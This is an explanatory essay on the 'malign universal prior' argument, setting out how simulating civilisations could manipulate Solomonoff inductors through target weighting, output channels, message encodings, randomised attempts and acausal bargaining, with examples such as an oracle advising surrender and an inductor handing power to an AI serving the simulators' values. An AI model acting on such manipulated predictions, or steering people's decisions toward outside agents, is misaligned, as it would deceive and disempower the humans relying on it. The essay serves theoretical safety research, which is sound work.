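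When inductors use different universal machines, *a* and M have to be calculated separately for each machine, counting in M only the inductors who use it. If the simulators give a share s of their output to the users of one machine, their odds there are s × a/M. Leading on that machine therefore takes a share above M/a, and the simulators can lead on every machine only if these M/a values add up to less than 1. If *a* is tiny on one machine, its M/a alone can be 1 or more, so even simulators with a large lead elsewhere would do well to ignore that machine.

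Christiano's 2016 post reached a similar conclusion by a different route, using a standard rule that scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If one string turns up three quarters of the time and another one quarter, a forecaster who states those probabilities scores −0.81 bits on average, while one who calls the strings equally likely scores −1. No forecast has a better average score than one that states the true frequencies.

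Christiano applies this to all the strings that inductors feed into important uses of the prior. Simulators who write these strings with the right frequencies forecast that collection as well as possible. As the inductors observe more data, the weight of the simulators' programs rises on average relative to that of any other forecaster. The average counts each important inductor in proportion to its importance, so the simulators' relative weight can still fall with an unusual one. It also falls if they misjudge the frequencies. A forecaster who reverses the probabilities in the example scores −1.6, which is lower than the score of a forecaster who knows nothing.

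### How many bits the weighting could save

Restricting the output to a fraction 1/N of the strings saves log₂ N bits on each remaining string. Simulators have hardly any reason to care about inductors whose universal machine gives the simulators' universe little weight. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a machine from the favourable set, which saves 20 to 30 bits. Xu also estimates that perhaps one in a thousand decisions that rely on the prior is important, which saves another 10 bits, for a total of 30 to 40.

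Both fractions are guesses, and no one has data on civilisations to check them against. Xu acknowledges this for the universal machines and calls one in a thousand a conservative figure for the decisions. Adding the two savings also assumes that inductors with favourable machines make important decisions as often as other inductors do. The total would fall by about 7 bits if one decision in ten were important instead of one in a thousand, and rise by about 10 bits if one in a million were.

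Whether 30 to 40 bits is enough depends on *a*, for which published estimates differ widely. Christiano guessed that *a* is between one in a million and one in a billion, which would set the simulators back 20 to 30 bits. Xu's 30 to 40 bits alone would then let them at least break even, and in the best case lead by a million to one. Xu's own estimate of 16 bytes for a Game of Life universe puts *a* at 2^(−128), which would leave the simulators 88 to 98 bits behind even with those 30 to 40 bits.

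But Xu's two fractions cover only which universes use a favourable machine and which decisions matter. The simulators also discard nearly all the places from which a program could read bits, because those places are not connected to any inductor. For example, they never need to copy the string printed by a program that reads the brightness of a random patch of a random star. The condition a > M accounts for all these selections together. If *a* is 2^(−128), the selection of places would have to supply the missing 88 to 98 bits.

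Xu also gives a much larger number. By the time an inductor makes an important decision, its observations indicate that it uses the prior, that the decision matters, and which universal machine it has. Xu estimates that the information needed for this is a megabyte or more and infers that every remaining candidate program is at least a million bytes long. Simulators, whose universe might take 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify, would then have almost the whole megabyte to spare. Xu concedes that this reasoning may be backwards.

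The inference confuses the length of the data with the length of the program that prints it. A short program can print a megabyte of data, as the intended hypothesis does. By Hutter's figures, it needs about 16,000 bits for the physics and a hundred or more for the location, however long the camera runs. The savings depend on how rare important inductors are in the prior, and a long record of observations can describe a fact that isn't especially rare.

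### Whether important strings are already simple

M would be much larger if important strings tended to have short descriptions, and a participant in a later discussion argued that they do. On this view, a process that takes many bits to specify occurs rarely, so few people would benefit from predicting it. Whatever makes a string widely useful to predict should also provide a short way of generating it. The intended hypothesis would then already have most of the weight that simulators could gain by concentrating on important strings.

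Christiano disagreed, arguing that a camera a robot uses to make decisions is no simpler to locate than any other spot on Earth but matters far more. The universal prior gives the camera and a nearby pebble about the same weight, but simulators can ignore the pebble and target the camera.

His example works for an inductor's sensor, which the simulators have to copy. The objection is stronger for regularities that many people need to predict, such as the motion of planets, because these have short descriptions. But an inductor conditions on its whole observation string, including the exact position and noise of its camera, and those details take many bits to specify even when the prediction is about something simple.

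### Recognising an important use

The commenter who thought the simulators were merely guessing accepted that discarding could help, but distinguished two versions. In the weaker version, simulators use general arguments to rule out universes that could never support intelligent life. This takes little computation, and the commenter found it plausible that it would offset the complexity of specifying the simulators' own universe. In the stronger version, they also search through the possible outcomes of chance events for histories in which an inductor actually appears and gives them a lot of control. That could offset far more complexity, but the search runs into the halting problem, which forces the simulators to set deadlines.

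The simulators don't need to recognise important uses perfectly. Suppose their test lets through strings whose intended hypotheses have a total weight F, including some worthless strings. Each string that passes gets a share m/F of their output, so the odds are a/F. A test that lets through a thousand times too much weight lowers their odds by 10 bits. With *a* at 2^(−40) and M at 2^(−50), the odds would still be about even. Important strings that the test rejects get no output, so the inductors who observe them are safe, but this doesn't lower the simulators' odds with other inductors.

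The stronger search also takes less extra work than it seems, because simulators have to run a history in detail to recover the observation string at all, and by then they know whether it contains an inductor. They waste effort only on histories that turn out to contain none. If only one history in a thousand leads to an important use, they must run a thousand to find one target. If that takes too much computation, they can use statistics to choose which universes to sample, and give up the 10 bits that a complete search would have saved.

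An inductor's importance is harder to judge than its presence, because importance depends on what happens after the inductor makes its prediction. The simulators may have to stop the simulation at that moment, since running it further can require them to know the prior's answer. They can see that an inductor is about to choose a program to run, and how many resources it controls, but they have to estimate what a false prediction would change. They may therefore give too little of their output to an inductor whose decision has large consequences they can't foresee, and too much to one that only looks powerful.

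The remaining uncertainty is about *a*, which Christiano claims exceeds M. His argument compares programs that read bits from somewhere a civilisation controls with programs that happen to read the sensor of an important inductor. Both kinds have to compute a universe with intelligent life in it. He thinks the first kind have far more weight, because a civilisation that wants programs to read its messages can choose where to put them, while people who build a camera don't consider which programs might read it. This argument works only if the simulators can tell which places programs are likely to read.

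## Choosing an output channel and a data format without feedback

After simulators choose which inductors to target and what share of their output each gets, they still have to write the strings somewhere in their own universe, and they can never learn from observation which events a program reads as output.

Steiner has his simulators look for *Schelling points*, options that people converge on when they have to make the same choice and can't communicate. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without having agreed on a place or time, and many answered Grand Central Station at noon. Steiner imagines a universe with a coordinate system that is obvious to everyone who lives there, so certain places stand out in the same way.

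The comparison fits only in part. In New York, the station is the right answer partly because people expect each other to choose it, and if everybody expected the Empire State Building, that would be the right answer instead. But the simulators' expectations can't change the weight the universal prior gives to a program. If they all agreed that the largest star was the obvious place to write, but hardly any short program read from it, they would be wasting their effort. They have to estimate how much weight the prior gives to programs that read from each place in each encoding, and write accordingly.

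Whoever builds the inductor chooses its universal machine and data format, and the simulators can study what builders tend to choose. But the builders aren't trying to coordinate with them, so the simulators must match the builders' choices on their own.

Program length depends on which universal machine an inductor uses, so the best output channel can differ between inductors. Christiano's 2016 rule, quoted in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, allows for this by including the channel in the weight that counts towards an inductor's share.

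### Where to write

A reader of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* asked what counts as the output of a program that computes a universe. If a Game of Life program prints the final state of its grid, the grid's inhabitants have little control over the result. If it prints every state in order, the output is already too long for anyone to read by the time intelligent life appears. Xu answered that the prior contains all of these programs, along with programs for every other computable way of reading the grid, so only their lengths matter.

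Most channels that people could easily control require programs that are too long. Xu describes a program that computes our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. Anyone able to move iron to and from the Moon would control the output, but they would gain almost nothing, because the program has to define iron, the Moon and the year 2100, which makes it very long.

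Inhabitants of the Game of Life could do better by using cells close to the pattern their universe started from, because a program needs only a short address to find them. A square extending 1,000 cells from the centre in each direction contains about four million cells, and picking one of them takes about 22 bits. If the square extends a billion cells in each direction, picking one takes about 62 bits. A typical cell in the larger square therefore has about a trillionth of the weight of a cell in the smaller one, although a few distant cells with round coordinates have more. Christiano points out that weight has to fall off with distance on any machine, because the total weight is finite and the grid is infinite.

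He also expects a single cell to be a better place to write than any large object, because the program already holds the cell's value in memory and only has to print it. Reading a hard drive would take extra code. Kosoy's simulators likewise write in the simplest microscopic features of their universe that they can control.

The simulators' universe may have no grid and no obvious centre, so Christiano also considers other places to write the string. The simulators could run particle collisions at energies that never occur naturally and encode bits in how the collisions happen. They could arrange matter in star-sized clumps, send signals out to infinity, or shape the distribution of matter as their universe comes apart. Some of these places can be found without an address. For example, a rule could read from the highest-energy events, and the simulators can make sure that those events are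 theirs. They can also make many copies of the string, which proportionally raises the chance that a rule reading from some typical structure will find one.

Christiano supposes, using made-up figures, that one reading rule in 2^1000 prints the signal of a particular camera on Earth, while one in 2^600 prints data from the highest-energy events. Simulators who control those events would then gain an advantage of 2^400 from the choice of channel alone, before dividing their output among targets. Steiner expects a far smaller advantage. He thinks the rules for reading data out may be slightly simpler for the simulators' universe, and that most of the difference between the hypotheses comes from the bits needed to pick out one person from others like them. He describes this judgement as "just eyeballing it".

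### When the reading starts

A simple place to write is useless if the program reads it before the simulators have anything to write. A commenter on Steiner's post pointed out that the simulators must finish all the computation needed to learn what to write before the simplest reading point. Xu's cells have the same problem, because the shortest rule for sampling a cell starts at step zero. By the time life appears, the program has already printed a long string that matches nobody's data.

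Xu replies that a short program can specify a large number. The number 2^200 has 61 digits, but a program needs only the exponent, which takes eight bits, and an instruction to raise 2 to it. Simulators who are ready at some step can wait for the next power of two, which is at most twice that step. So a civilisation that finished its calculations ten billion years into its universe's history would have to wait no more than another ten billion. To begin writing at exactly the right step, it would have to know its universe's age to the step.

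Xu also mentions busy beaver numbers, the longest running times that halting programs of a given size can reach. These take even fewer bits to specify, but they are too far apart to be of much use. For Turing machines with two symbols and five states, the number is about 47 million steps, which is probably too early for intelligent life. For six states, it is so large that nobody could write out its digits, and the simulators' universe might run down long before that step.

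*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* lists late starts as an obstacle for simulators, a point it credits to the researcher Abram Demski. According to the post, the simple solutions face another obstacle, because the program has to do without a definition of intelligence. A program that waited for a civilisation to appear would have to define a civilisation, and a program with that definition could go straight to the inductor and leave out the simulators. Starting at a power of two avoids the definition, but it restricts the simulators to a few widely spaced moments.

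A rule can instead wait for a signal. Christiano suggests channels that print only under conditions that have never occurred naturally but that the simulators can create, such as a collision above a certain energy. The simulators could then start the reading when they were ready by causing the first such collision.

The shortest output rule reads a cell at every step, but Xu allows that it may be impossible to build a machine that sets a cell to any desired value that often. In that case, even simulators who finish their computing beforehand would have to use the simplest rule they can keep up with, such as one that reads the cell once in a large round number of steps. That would also leave them time to think between bits.

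### What to write

At the chosen place, Steiner's simulators put a "start reading" code in front of the observation string and the false continuation.

The code marks the start of the message, and the program has to contain the same code to look for it. If the place has already held 2^40 bits that look random, a code much shorter than 40 bits has probably appeared there by chance, and the program will start at the wrong point. In a place where nothing has ever happened, a single live cell could be enough to mark the start.

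The code also distinguishes the messages from one another. Suppose the simulators write eight messages and give each its own three-bit label. For every label, the prior contains a program that searches for it and prints whatever follows, and the eight programs are equally long. The simulators therefore don't have to guess which label a program searches for, though they still have to guess that short programs search for labels in this place.

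The simulators can divide their output unequally by giving messages labels of different lengths. If no label is the beginning of another, a message with a one-bit label gets half of the output and one with a three-bit label gets an eighth. To give an inductor a share *q* of the output, they can use a label of log₂(1/*q*) bits for its message.

The observation string must be in the inductor's own format, which the simulators can learn because the camera and its software are part of the universe they simulate. One critic of Xu's post argued that a string has no meaning outside a particular application, so promoting one makes no sense without knowing how someone will interpret it. Xu replied that the simulators would know the interpretation because they model the decisions themselves. The critic's example was someone who uses the prior to check a random number generator on 64-bit strings. Simulators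 would have no interest in those strings, and importance weighting would remove them from their list.

Simulating the inductor doesn't show the simulators how a program converts events in their own universe into bits, so they have to choose an encoding for the message without learning whether any program uses it.

### What a wrong encoding does

Suppose the inductor has seen 0110 and the simulators want it to expect a 1 next. They send five photons that spell 01101, using a high frequency for 1 and a low frequency for 0. Christiano gave a similar example in reply to the AI researcher Michael Cohen, who had asked whether simulators who cared only about making the next output bit a 1 would find every available action equally good. Christiano also wrote his story of the 22-state machine in response to a critical post by Cohen.

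A program that reads the frequencies as the simulators intend prints 01101. One that swaps the meanings of the frequencies prints 10010, and one that reads the photons in reverse order prints 10110. The inductor's first bit was 0, so both of these programs are excluded from the sum at that bit, and their fifth bits don't affect the prediction.

If the simulators guess the encoding wrong, they lose weight, but the opposite prediction does not gain any. Only programs that decode the whole observation string correctly remain, and they will normally decode the next photon the same way. For example, if the first four photons decode to 0110 and the same reading gives 1 for the fifth, a program that prints 01100 needs an extra instruction to change its reading after the fourth photon, which makes it longer. Accidental matches are negligible with realistic data, since a garbled copy of a thousand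 random-looking bits matches the original with probability 2^(−1000).

Christiano agrees with Cohen that the simulators can't raise the fraction of all strings that start with a 1, or change any other property that treats 0 and 1 alike. His argument only requires them to change what follows one particular string.

How much weight the simulators lose to reversed encodings depends on the universal machine. Xu expects a rule that prints a cell's value directly to be simpler than one that reverses it, which would favour simulators who use the direct encoding. Cohen uses a prior in which a rule and its reversal have equal weight, so choosing between them reduces the simulators' weight by a factor of two.

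### Cohen's argument from ignorance

Cohen's objection concerns the choice of channel as a whole. He describes each hypothesis as a Turing machine with an input tape, an output tape and several work tapes that hold the universe and its inhabitants. An instruction table determines what the machine does in each situation, with separate entries for the output tape and the work tapes. Cohen gives equal weight to all machines with the same number of states.

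He then counts the possibilities for a small machine with ten states and two work tapes. A situation consists of the machine's state and the three symbols it is reading, one on the input tape and one on each work tape. With two possible symbols, that makes 10 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 80 situations. In each one, the machine can print a 0, print a 1 or print nothing. That gives 3^80 equally likely output rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty.

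The inhabitants can discover everything about the work tapes without removing any of these 127 bits. Cohen imagines them finding out that state 7 organises their whole world. They would still have learned nothing about what the machine prints in state 7. Simulators who build a beacon around some central feature of their physics are assuming, without evidence, that what matters inside their universe also matters to the output.

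Cohen argues that intelligence doesn't help here. Suppose the simulators choose their guess at random, giving each possible rule some probability. The entropy, which is the average number of bits needed to specify the true rule, is 127 bits here, so the base-2 logarithm of the probability they give the true rule can't exceed −127 on average. A civilisation with mistaken beliefs about the distribution does worse. Cohen compares this with the no-free-lunch theorems of optimisation, which say that no search method beats any other when every possible problem is equally likely.

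Cohen also doubts that rational simulators would act on such a guess. A sensible gambler offered either a certain payment of 0.9 or a bet that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability takes the 0.9, rather than tossing a coin and treating the bet as a certain 1 if it comes up heads. Likewise, simulators who know that any given channel almost certainly does nothing should use their resources elsewhere. If they devote themselves to one channel anyway, they are acting on a superstition, and Christiano's argument needs that superstition to be correct. Cohen concludes that the program would have to produce this behaviour, which would make it longer.

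### Why ignorance does not settle the odds

Christiano accepts the information theory but thinks it doesn't affect the result, because the intended hypothesis also needs a particular output rule. If the possibility of reversed bits halves the weight that the simulators control, it also halves the weight of the programs that print the camera's signal, so the odds between them don't change.

He also argues that Cohen has counted the wrong rules. None of the 3^80 rules would print a camera's signal, because each responds only to the machine's state and the symbols it is reading. A program needs many more states to find a camera and interpret its signal. The comparison should therefore be between longer programs, some of which add far more to the machine than others. Most of them print garbage that nobody could control, but the simulators can ignore these because garbage doesn't match any inductor's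 data.

Cohen accepted that some output rules add fewer states than others, and that he had been wrong to describe the simulators as having maximum uncertainty. They know the output is probably simple relative to their own world. If they write a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere, for example, they increase the chance that their program's output contains it. He still thought this knowledge gave them only very limited and imprecise control.

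But simulators can control a large weight even when the entropy is high. Suppose that one rule has a weight of 2^(−10) and 2^100 other rules share the rest equally. The entropy is almost 100 bits, yet simulators who always write for the favoured rule control about a thousandth of the total weight. Cohen's bound applies to the average logarithm of their guess, which is very low because it includes all the cases in which they wrote for the wrong rule. Those cases add nothing to their weight *a*, which is a sum over the programs they control. In Cohen's uniform example, the two measures agree because every rule has a weight of about 2^(−127).

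Choosing a channel differs from gambling for a similar reason. The inductor's beliefs depend on the ratio between the weights of hypotheses, and conditioning removes all the programs for which the guess was wrong. A channel that works with probability 2^(−600) can therefore be worth choosing, though it would be worthless if the simulators' influence were proportional to that probability. If the camera's rule has a weight of 2^(−1000), a channel with a weight of 2^(−600) is more than enough. The simulators only have to believe that the inductor's other explanations are even less likely than their guess. Christiano later agreed that simulators who understood their situation well would do better to concentrate on the best set of channels than to choose at random.

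He challenged Cohen to name a plausible rule for reading a camera where he could not find a simpler rule that reads something a civilisation controls. For example, if a program searched its universe for an interesting structure and read from that, the simulators could build a more interesting one.

Christiano sees one real difficulty with this. A camera on Earth exists early in the history of its universe, when a program has few other interesting structures to distinguish it from. Simulators write much later, when their universe is full of other structures. He tentatively concludes that simulators have an overwhelming advantage if the fraction of their universe they devote to writing is larger than the fraction of the inductor's universe made up of cameras, and if they keep writing for a much larger part of history.

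The simulators' channel also has to outweigh the sensors of all important inductors together because, as Cohen pointed out, the simulators write many strings, so any one camera's string gets only a share of their output. The condition a > M applies here too. In Christiano's illustration, 2^50 important sensors with a weight of 2^(−1000) each would weigh 2^(−950) in total, and the simulators would still lead by a factor of 2^350. If the channel were only 40 bits simpler than a typical camera, the same 2^50 sensors would put the simulators behind by a factor of about a thousand.

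### Channels that are already in use

Cohen also argues that the simulators should assume their program began printing long ago. In his model, a random output rule prints something in two situations out of three, so after ten different situations only one rule in 59,049 has still printed nothing. A simple machine would therefore normally start printing well before life appeared, unless it had extra instructions to wait.

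Cohen thinks that if the output has matched somebody's data so far, the simulators should expect it to come from the most complicated features of their world. If a simple part of their world had supplied the bits, a much simpler machine could have printed them without computing everything else. The simulators should also disturb their world as little as possible, since it already produces matching output. At most, they could make it develop in the way they want outsiders to expect. Someone who wanted outsiders to believe that virtue is rewarded, for example, might reward virtuous neighbours.

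This influence would be vague and hard to achieve. If one inhabitant in a thousand cares about other universes, the other 999 may not mind what happens in a remote place, but they will not let a small minority reshape the most complex features of their society.

Christiano replies, as he did to the argument about survival, that the simulators would target channels that haven't started. If a channel has already printed bits that match no inductor's data, the simulators can't restore its weight. He thinks a channel that has matched some inductor's data by accident is much less likely than one that hasn't started. The intended hypothesis also needs a late start, since it must print nothing until somebody builds the camera. So the simulators can write for channels that haven't started without believing that their own program has one.

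Cohen's argument about simple corners also applies only to what a corner contained before anyone interfered with it. A civilisation can put a complicated string in a location with a very short address.

Cohen has shown that if all output rules had equal weight, no place for the output would be better than another. Christiano has shown that ignorance of the rule affects both hypotheses, and that the simulators can take advantage of unequal weights. The result depends on how unequal the weights are, which neither has calculated for any particular machine. One could in principle begin by listing the shortest programs that compute the Game of Life and print something from it. Cohen later estimated that guessing a channel well takes a few tens of bits, far fewer than the 127 bits in his first example.

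## Spreading effort over many inductors and channels

Simulators who are unsure which output channel works can write the same message in many places at once, put messages for many inductors into a single channel, or randomly decide whether to make the attempt, so that it happens in, say, only one history out of a hundred. In the odds aq/m, writing in more places raises *a*, dividing a channel among inductors lowers each one's *q*, and acting at random lowers *a* but saves resources.

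### One message on many channels

The weights of channels add up. Suppose the best channel has a weight of 2^(−40) and a thousand others have a weight of 2^(−50) each. Simulators who write in all of them nearly double *a*, which improves their odds with every inductor by about one bit. If the thousand extra channels each had a weight of 2^(−60), writing in all of them would add 0.1%. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests that weight falls off so fast with complexity that simulators might get most of the available influence from very small regions of space.

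Writing in a few cells near the centre of a grid takes a civilisation almost no effort, while arranging matter in star-sized clumps takes a great deal. Xu expects simulators to concentrate on channels they can easily control, and to avoid those they could use only by damaging something they value. A channel of weight *c* improves the odds by a fraction c/a, so each additional channel helps less than the last.

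Some channels conflict. Suppose two programs start reading a cell at the same moment, and one prints its value at every step while the other prints it at every second step. If the simulators hold each bit for two steps, the slower program prints the message correctly, but the faster one prints every bit twice. The simulators do better by always using the heavier channel than by choosing at random in proportion to weight, the method Christiano's 2016 post suggests. With weights of 3 and 1, the heavier channel gives them 3 units of weight, while choosing in proportion gives them an average of 2.5 (three quarters of 3 plus one quarter of 1).

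The simulators can also write different strings in different channels. Suppose one inductor's machine gives channel X a weight of 2^(−40) and channel Y a weight of 2^(−60), and another inductor's machine gives them the reverse weights. The simulators can write the first inductor's string in X and the second's in Y, and both strings get nearly the full weight. If all inductors weigh the channels alike, dividing the channels this way gains nothing, because giving a string half of the channels by weight is the same as giving it half of every channel.

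Simulators who succeed might gain control of an inductor's universe and write from there as well. Xu thinks this snowballing could be quite strong or amount to nothing. If the captured universe takes 20 more bits to specify than the simulators' own, writing there adds only about a millionth to their weight, so simulators whose own universe is already simple would gain little from it on that machine.

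### Many strings on one channel

Simulators can divide a channel among inductors by giving them labels of different lengths, as described in the previous section. They can also choose at random. In a passage from Christiano's 2016 post, quoted in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the simulators pick one inductor at random from their weighted list, estimate what it will observe, and write that down.

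Choosing inductors at random divides a program's weight among them only if the simulators' universe contains real chance events. A program can use some of the universal machine's coin flips to decide the random events in the universe it computes. If the simulators target a particular inductor when an event with probability 1/8 happens, an eighth of the program's weight goes to histories in which they write that inductor's string. In a universe without chance events, the simulators would make the same pick in every program that computes it, and the other inductors would get no weight, so the simulators would have to use labels to divide it.

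With either method, simulators whose *a* is smaller than M, the total weight of the intended hypotheses, still have to choose.

### Dividing a limited output

To match the intended hypothesis for a particular inductor, simulators need to devote a share q = m/a of their output to that inductor, where *m* is the intended hypothesis's weight. Suppose *a* is 2^(−40) for three inductors, and the intended hypothesis has weight 2^(−45) for the easy one, 2^(−42) for the medium one and 2^(−40) for the hard one. Matching it then takes 1/32, 1/4 and all of the output, respectively. Suppose also that swaying the inductors' decisions is worth 1, 2 and 2, in the same order.

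If the simulators' gain is proportional to how strongly the inductor believes their continuation, putting all their output into the hard inductor gets them even odds there and a gain of half of 2, or 1. If they instead reach even odds on the easy and medium inductors, they gain half of 3, or 1.5, and still have 23/32 of their output left. The table shows what they can do with the remainder.

| Division of the output | Easy | Medium | Hard | Value gained |
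|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the hard inductor | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Even odds with the other two, rest unused | 3.1% | 25% | 0% | 1.50 |
| Best division between the easy and medium | 22.5% | 77.5% | 0% | 2.39 |
| In proportion to V | 20% | 40% | 40% | 2.67 |
| Best division among all three | 14.4% | 45.2% | 40.4% | 2.68 |

A useful rule of thumb is to rank inductors by V divided by the share needed to match the intended hypothesis, which here gives 32, 8 and 2. This ratio measures the simulators' gain per unit from the first bit of output they give an inductor. They can therefore use it to decide the order in which to add inductors, but not how much output to give each one. The hard inductor ranks last but still gets 40% of the output in the best division, because once the others have received their shares, they largely believe the simulators and more output would change their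 beliefs only slightly.

Christiano's rule weights each inductor by V and *a*. Since *a* is the same for all three inductors here, the rule divides the output in proportion to V, and the result is within 1% of the best possible. The rule does much worse if the list includes an important inductor that the simulators have no hope of winning. Suppose a fourth inductor is worth 100, but matching its intended hypothesis would take a thousand times the simulators' total output. Christiano's rule then gives it 95% of the output, and the total value falls from 2.67 to about 0.5. The ranking gives this inductor a score of only 0.1, and the simulators would do best to leave it out.

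The ranking can also fail because some inductors may act on a prediction only if they consider it more likely than not. Any output that leaves them below that point is wasted, so the simulators have a packing problem. Suppose one inductor needs 10% of the output and is worth 1, while another needs 95% and is worth 5. The ranking puts the first one ahead, with a score of 10 against about 5, which leaves too little output for the second. The simulators gain 1 when they could have gained 5. This matters less when there are many inductors and each needs only a small share.

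Swaying a more cautious inductor takes a much larger share of the simulators' output. If an inductor acts only on predictions it considers 99% likely, the simulators need odds of 99 to 1, which takes 99 times the share that gives them even odds. They then couldn't sway even the easy inductor in the example, because their whole output would give odds of only 32 to 1, or 97%. Simulators who could be wrong about *m* by a factor of eight would need eight times the calculated share to be safe.

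### Acting only some of the time

Simulators with better uses for their resources could make the attempt with a probability of 1% and otherwise devote themselves entirely to other things. Christiano estimated that they would lose 7 bits by doing this. Spending 1% of their resources in every history would not achieve the same thing, because running a hundredth of a simulation does not recover an observation string. Acting with a probability of 1% reduces the expected resources used for every part of the attempt, including the search.

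Simulators with a large lead lose little by acting with a probability of only 1%, which lowers their odds by about seven bits. If they lead by 1,000 to 1, their odds fall to 10 to 1, and they still have 91% of the inductor's belief for a hundredth of the expected effort. Simulators who start at even odds do much worse from the same policy, because their share drops from 50% to about 1%.

Cohen objected that randomising reduces the benefit along with the cost. If $100 is too much for you to pay for a pair of shoes, you can buy them with a probability of 1%, which costs $1 on average, but you get the shoes only one time in a hundred. He also couldn't see how tossing a coin between two policies could be worth more than either policy on its own.

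Christiano replied that influence is not proportional to weight. The weight of the simulators' string is proportional to the probability that they act, but the inductor's prediction depends on the ratio of that weight to the weights of other strings. Simulators with a lead of 1,000 to 1 therefore have far more weight than they need to control the prediction.

A mixture can beat both pure policies. Suppose the lead is 1,000 to 1 and a full attempt uses resources worth exactly V, the value of complete control over the decision. Simulators who always make the attempt get 99.9% of V but use resources worth V, so they end up slightly worse off than if they never tried. If they try with a probability of 3%, the odds are 30 to 1, so they get about 97% of V and use, on average, resources worth 3% of V.

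The argument requires the inductor to respond to the probability itself. Christiano says the simulators must either commit to the policy early enough for the inductor to reason about it, or be predictable enough that their choice correlates with its predictions. Chance events from the program's input also work, because the inductor's sum includes every way they could turn out. But suppose the simulators' universe has no chance events and they decide by looking up a remote digit of π. An inductor that can calculate that digit knows whether they act, and gives their string either its full weight or none. The simulators then gain, on average, 1% of what they would by always acting, as Cohen said.

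His objection also applies if the simulators don't keep to the policy. They spend resources only in the histories where the coin toss requires them to act, and in those histories they would save resources by ignoring it. If the inductor expects them to ignore it, it gives their string no weight.

Christiano notes that his reply depends on the absence of other strong competitors. Suppose two civilisations with equal weight want the same inductor, and the intended hypothesis has negligible weight. If one of them halves its weight on that inductor, its share falls from a half to a third. Without a rival, it could randomise with little loss because it had weight to spare, but it now needs that weight to compete.

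### Rivals who want different things

Xu considers the objection that civilisations have many different preferences, so for any decision, about as many should push one way as the other. On this view, each civilisation can foresee that its influence will be cancelled out, so none of them tries.

But cancelling doesn't restore the intended hypothesis. Suppose an inductor's camera is about to record a 1, and a hundred rival hypotheses each outweigh the intended one by 1,000 to 1. If fifty of them predict a 1 and fifty predict a 0, the inductor considers the two almost equally likely. The simulators gain nothing, and the inductor loses a prediction it would otherwise have got right. The inductor is safe only if the prospect of cancelling keeps the simulators from trying. But if most of them stay away, the few who try face little opposition.

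Xu doubts that rivals would be so evenly matched. Weight falls exponentially with complexity, so on any given universal machine one simple universe may have most of the influence. Civilisations with different values also care about different decisions, so even fewer would both live in a universe simple enough to matter and be interested in the same inductor.

In Xu's view, even a hundred equally strong rivals could share the inductors if each acted with a probability of 1%. Each would get about a hundredth of the resources on average, which could be worthwhile if the resources were vast. If their choices are independent, nobody acts in 37% of cases, exactly one acts in another 37%, and two or more collide in the remaining 26%. Because of the unused opportunities, each rival's average share is closer to 0.6% than to 1%.

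LessWrong's page *acausal trade* describes a similar game, in which players who can't communicate may each ask for a billion dollars, but the money is paid only if exactly one of them asks. With 20 players, the best shared policy is for each to ask with probability 1/20. Somebody then wins about 38% of the time, and each player's chance is worth about $19 million. Simulators who collide lose less than players who ask at the same time, because they divide the inductor's belief between them instead of getting nothing.

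Xu's scheme produces one winner at a time only if each rival makes the same choice in every program that contains it, as it would with the digit of π. If the choice depends instead on chance events within each universe, every rival's weight falls to a hundredth of its former value. The ratios between the weights stay the same, so the inductor still gives each rival 1% of its belief, as it would if all of them always acted, and the scheme only saves them effort.

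Any rival can gain by cheating. If 99 of them act with a probability of 1% and the other always acts, the cheat has a hundred times the weight of each of the rest and gets 100/199, or about half, of the inductor's belief. If everyone reasons like this, effort escalates. In a standard economic model of contests, each competitor's share of a prize is proportional to what it spends. With a hundred equal competitors, each does best to spend 0.99% of the prize's value to win an average of 1%, so together they spend 99% of it.

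Christiano therefore thinks it reasonably likely that rival simulators would bargain early in their histories to avoid this waste. They would put in only enough effort for simulators as a group to outweigh the other hypotheses. If each of a hundred rivals could outweigh those hypotheses by 1,000 to 1, each could act with a probability of one in a thousand and the group would still lead by 100 to 1.

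They would also need to agree on what to write. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* describes an outcome that all possible simulators would want, in which the inductor hands over power to an AI tasked with estimating the distribution of simulators' values as well as it can and then serving those values. Rivals who disagree about everything else could all write a continuation that leads to this outcome, and their influence would add up.

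The same post gives a reason to think influence may not cancel, even without a bargain. In its example, humanity asks a highly intelligent oracle whether to go to war with aliens or accept their territorial demands. The oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation and that the aliens' values are more common among civilisations than humanity's. Simulators are therefore more likely to favour the aliens, so the oracle advises giving in. The oracle counts simulations instead of weighing programs, but the post argues that the reasoning is essentially the same. If simulators' values lean one way on average, the more common values get more influence.

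### Bargaining without contact

The rivals can't send each other proposals, and none of them will ever find out whether another kept its side of a bargain. An agreement like this is called *acausal trade*, because each party does its part only because it predicts that the others will do theirs.

Xu argues that simulators wouldn't cheat, for the reasons that motivate functional decision theory. Under this theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is used. If a hundred rivals reason the same way, one that decides to cheat should conclude that the other 99 have too, and that cheating therefore gives it no advantage.

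If someone very like you faces the same choice, your decision to cooperate makes it more likely that they cooperate too. Douglas Hofstadter called this idea superrationality. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* applies it to civilisations in distant parts of a large universe or multiverse. If people take the values of distant civilisations into account, some of those civilisations are more likely to do the same for them.

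All of this depends on how similar the parties are. *Acausal trade* explains that the philosopher Gary Drescher's version requires agents who are identical or at least alike, so that each can infer from its own behaviour what the other will do. Simulators who have all discovered the universal prior and set out to manipulate it are alike in an important way, but they evolved under different physical laws, so a decision procedure that seems obvious in one universe may never occur to anyone in another.

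The civilisations also differ in weight, unlike the players in the billion-dollar game. One with a thousand times the weight of its rivals has no reason to accept the same 1% as everyone else. A bargain would probably have to give each party a share that reflects its weight, which depends on the inductor's machine. The simulators could calculate these weights for the universes they know about. But a civilisation that overlooks some rivals, or ranks them differently, will take a larger share than the others expect, and nobody will be able to correct the mistake.

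Commenters on Xu's post were sceptical. One thought that superrational agents might coordinate on manipulating a very small fraction of worlds, but that this would be hard and would matter only in those worlds. Another argued that living things care most about what distinguishes them from their neighbours, so the project would most likely lead to an intergalactic war within the simulators' own universe over which string to output. Xu replied that the exponential fall in weight and acausal trade made such a war unlikely.

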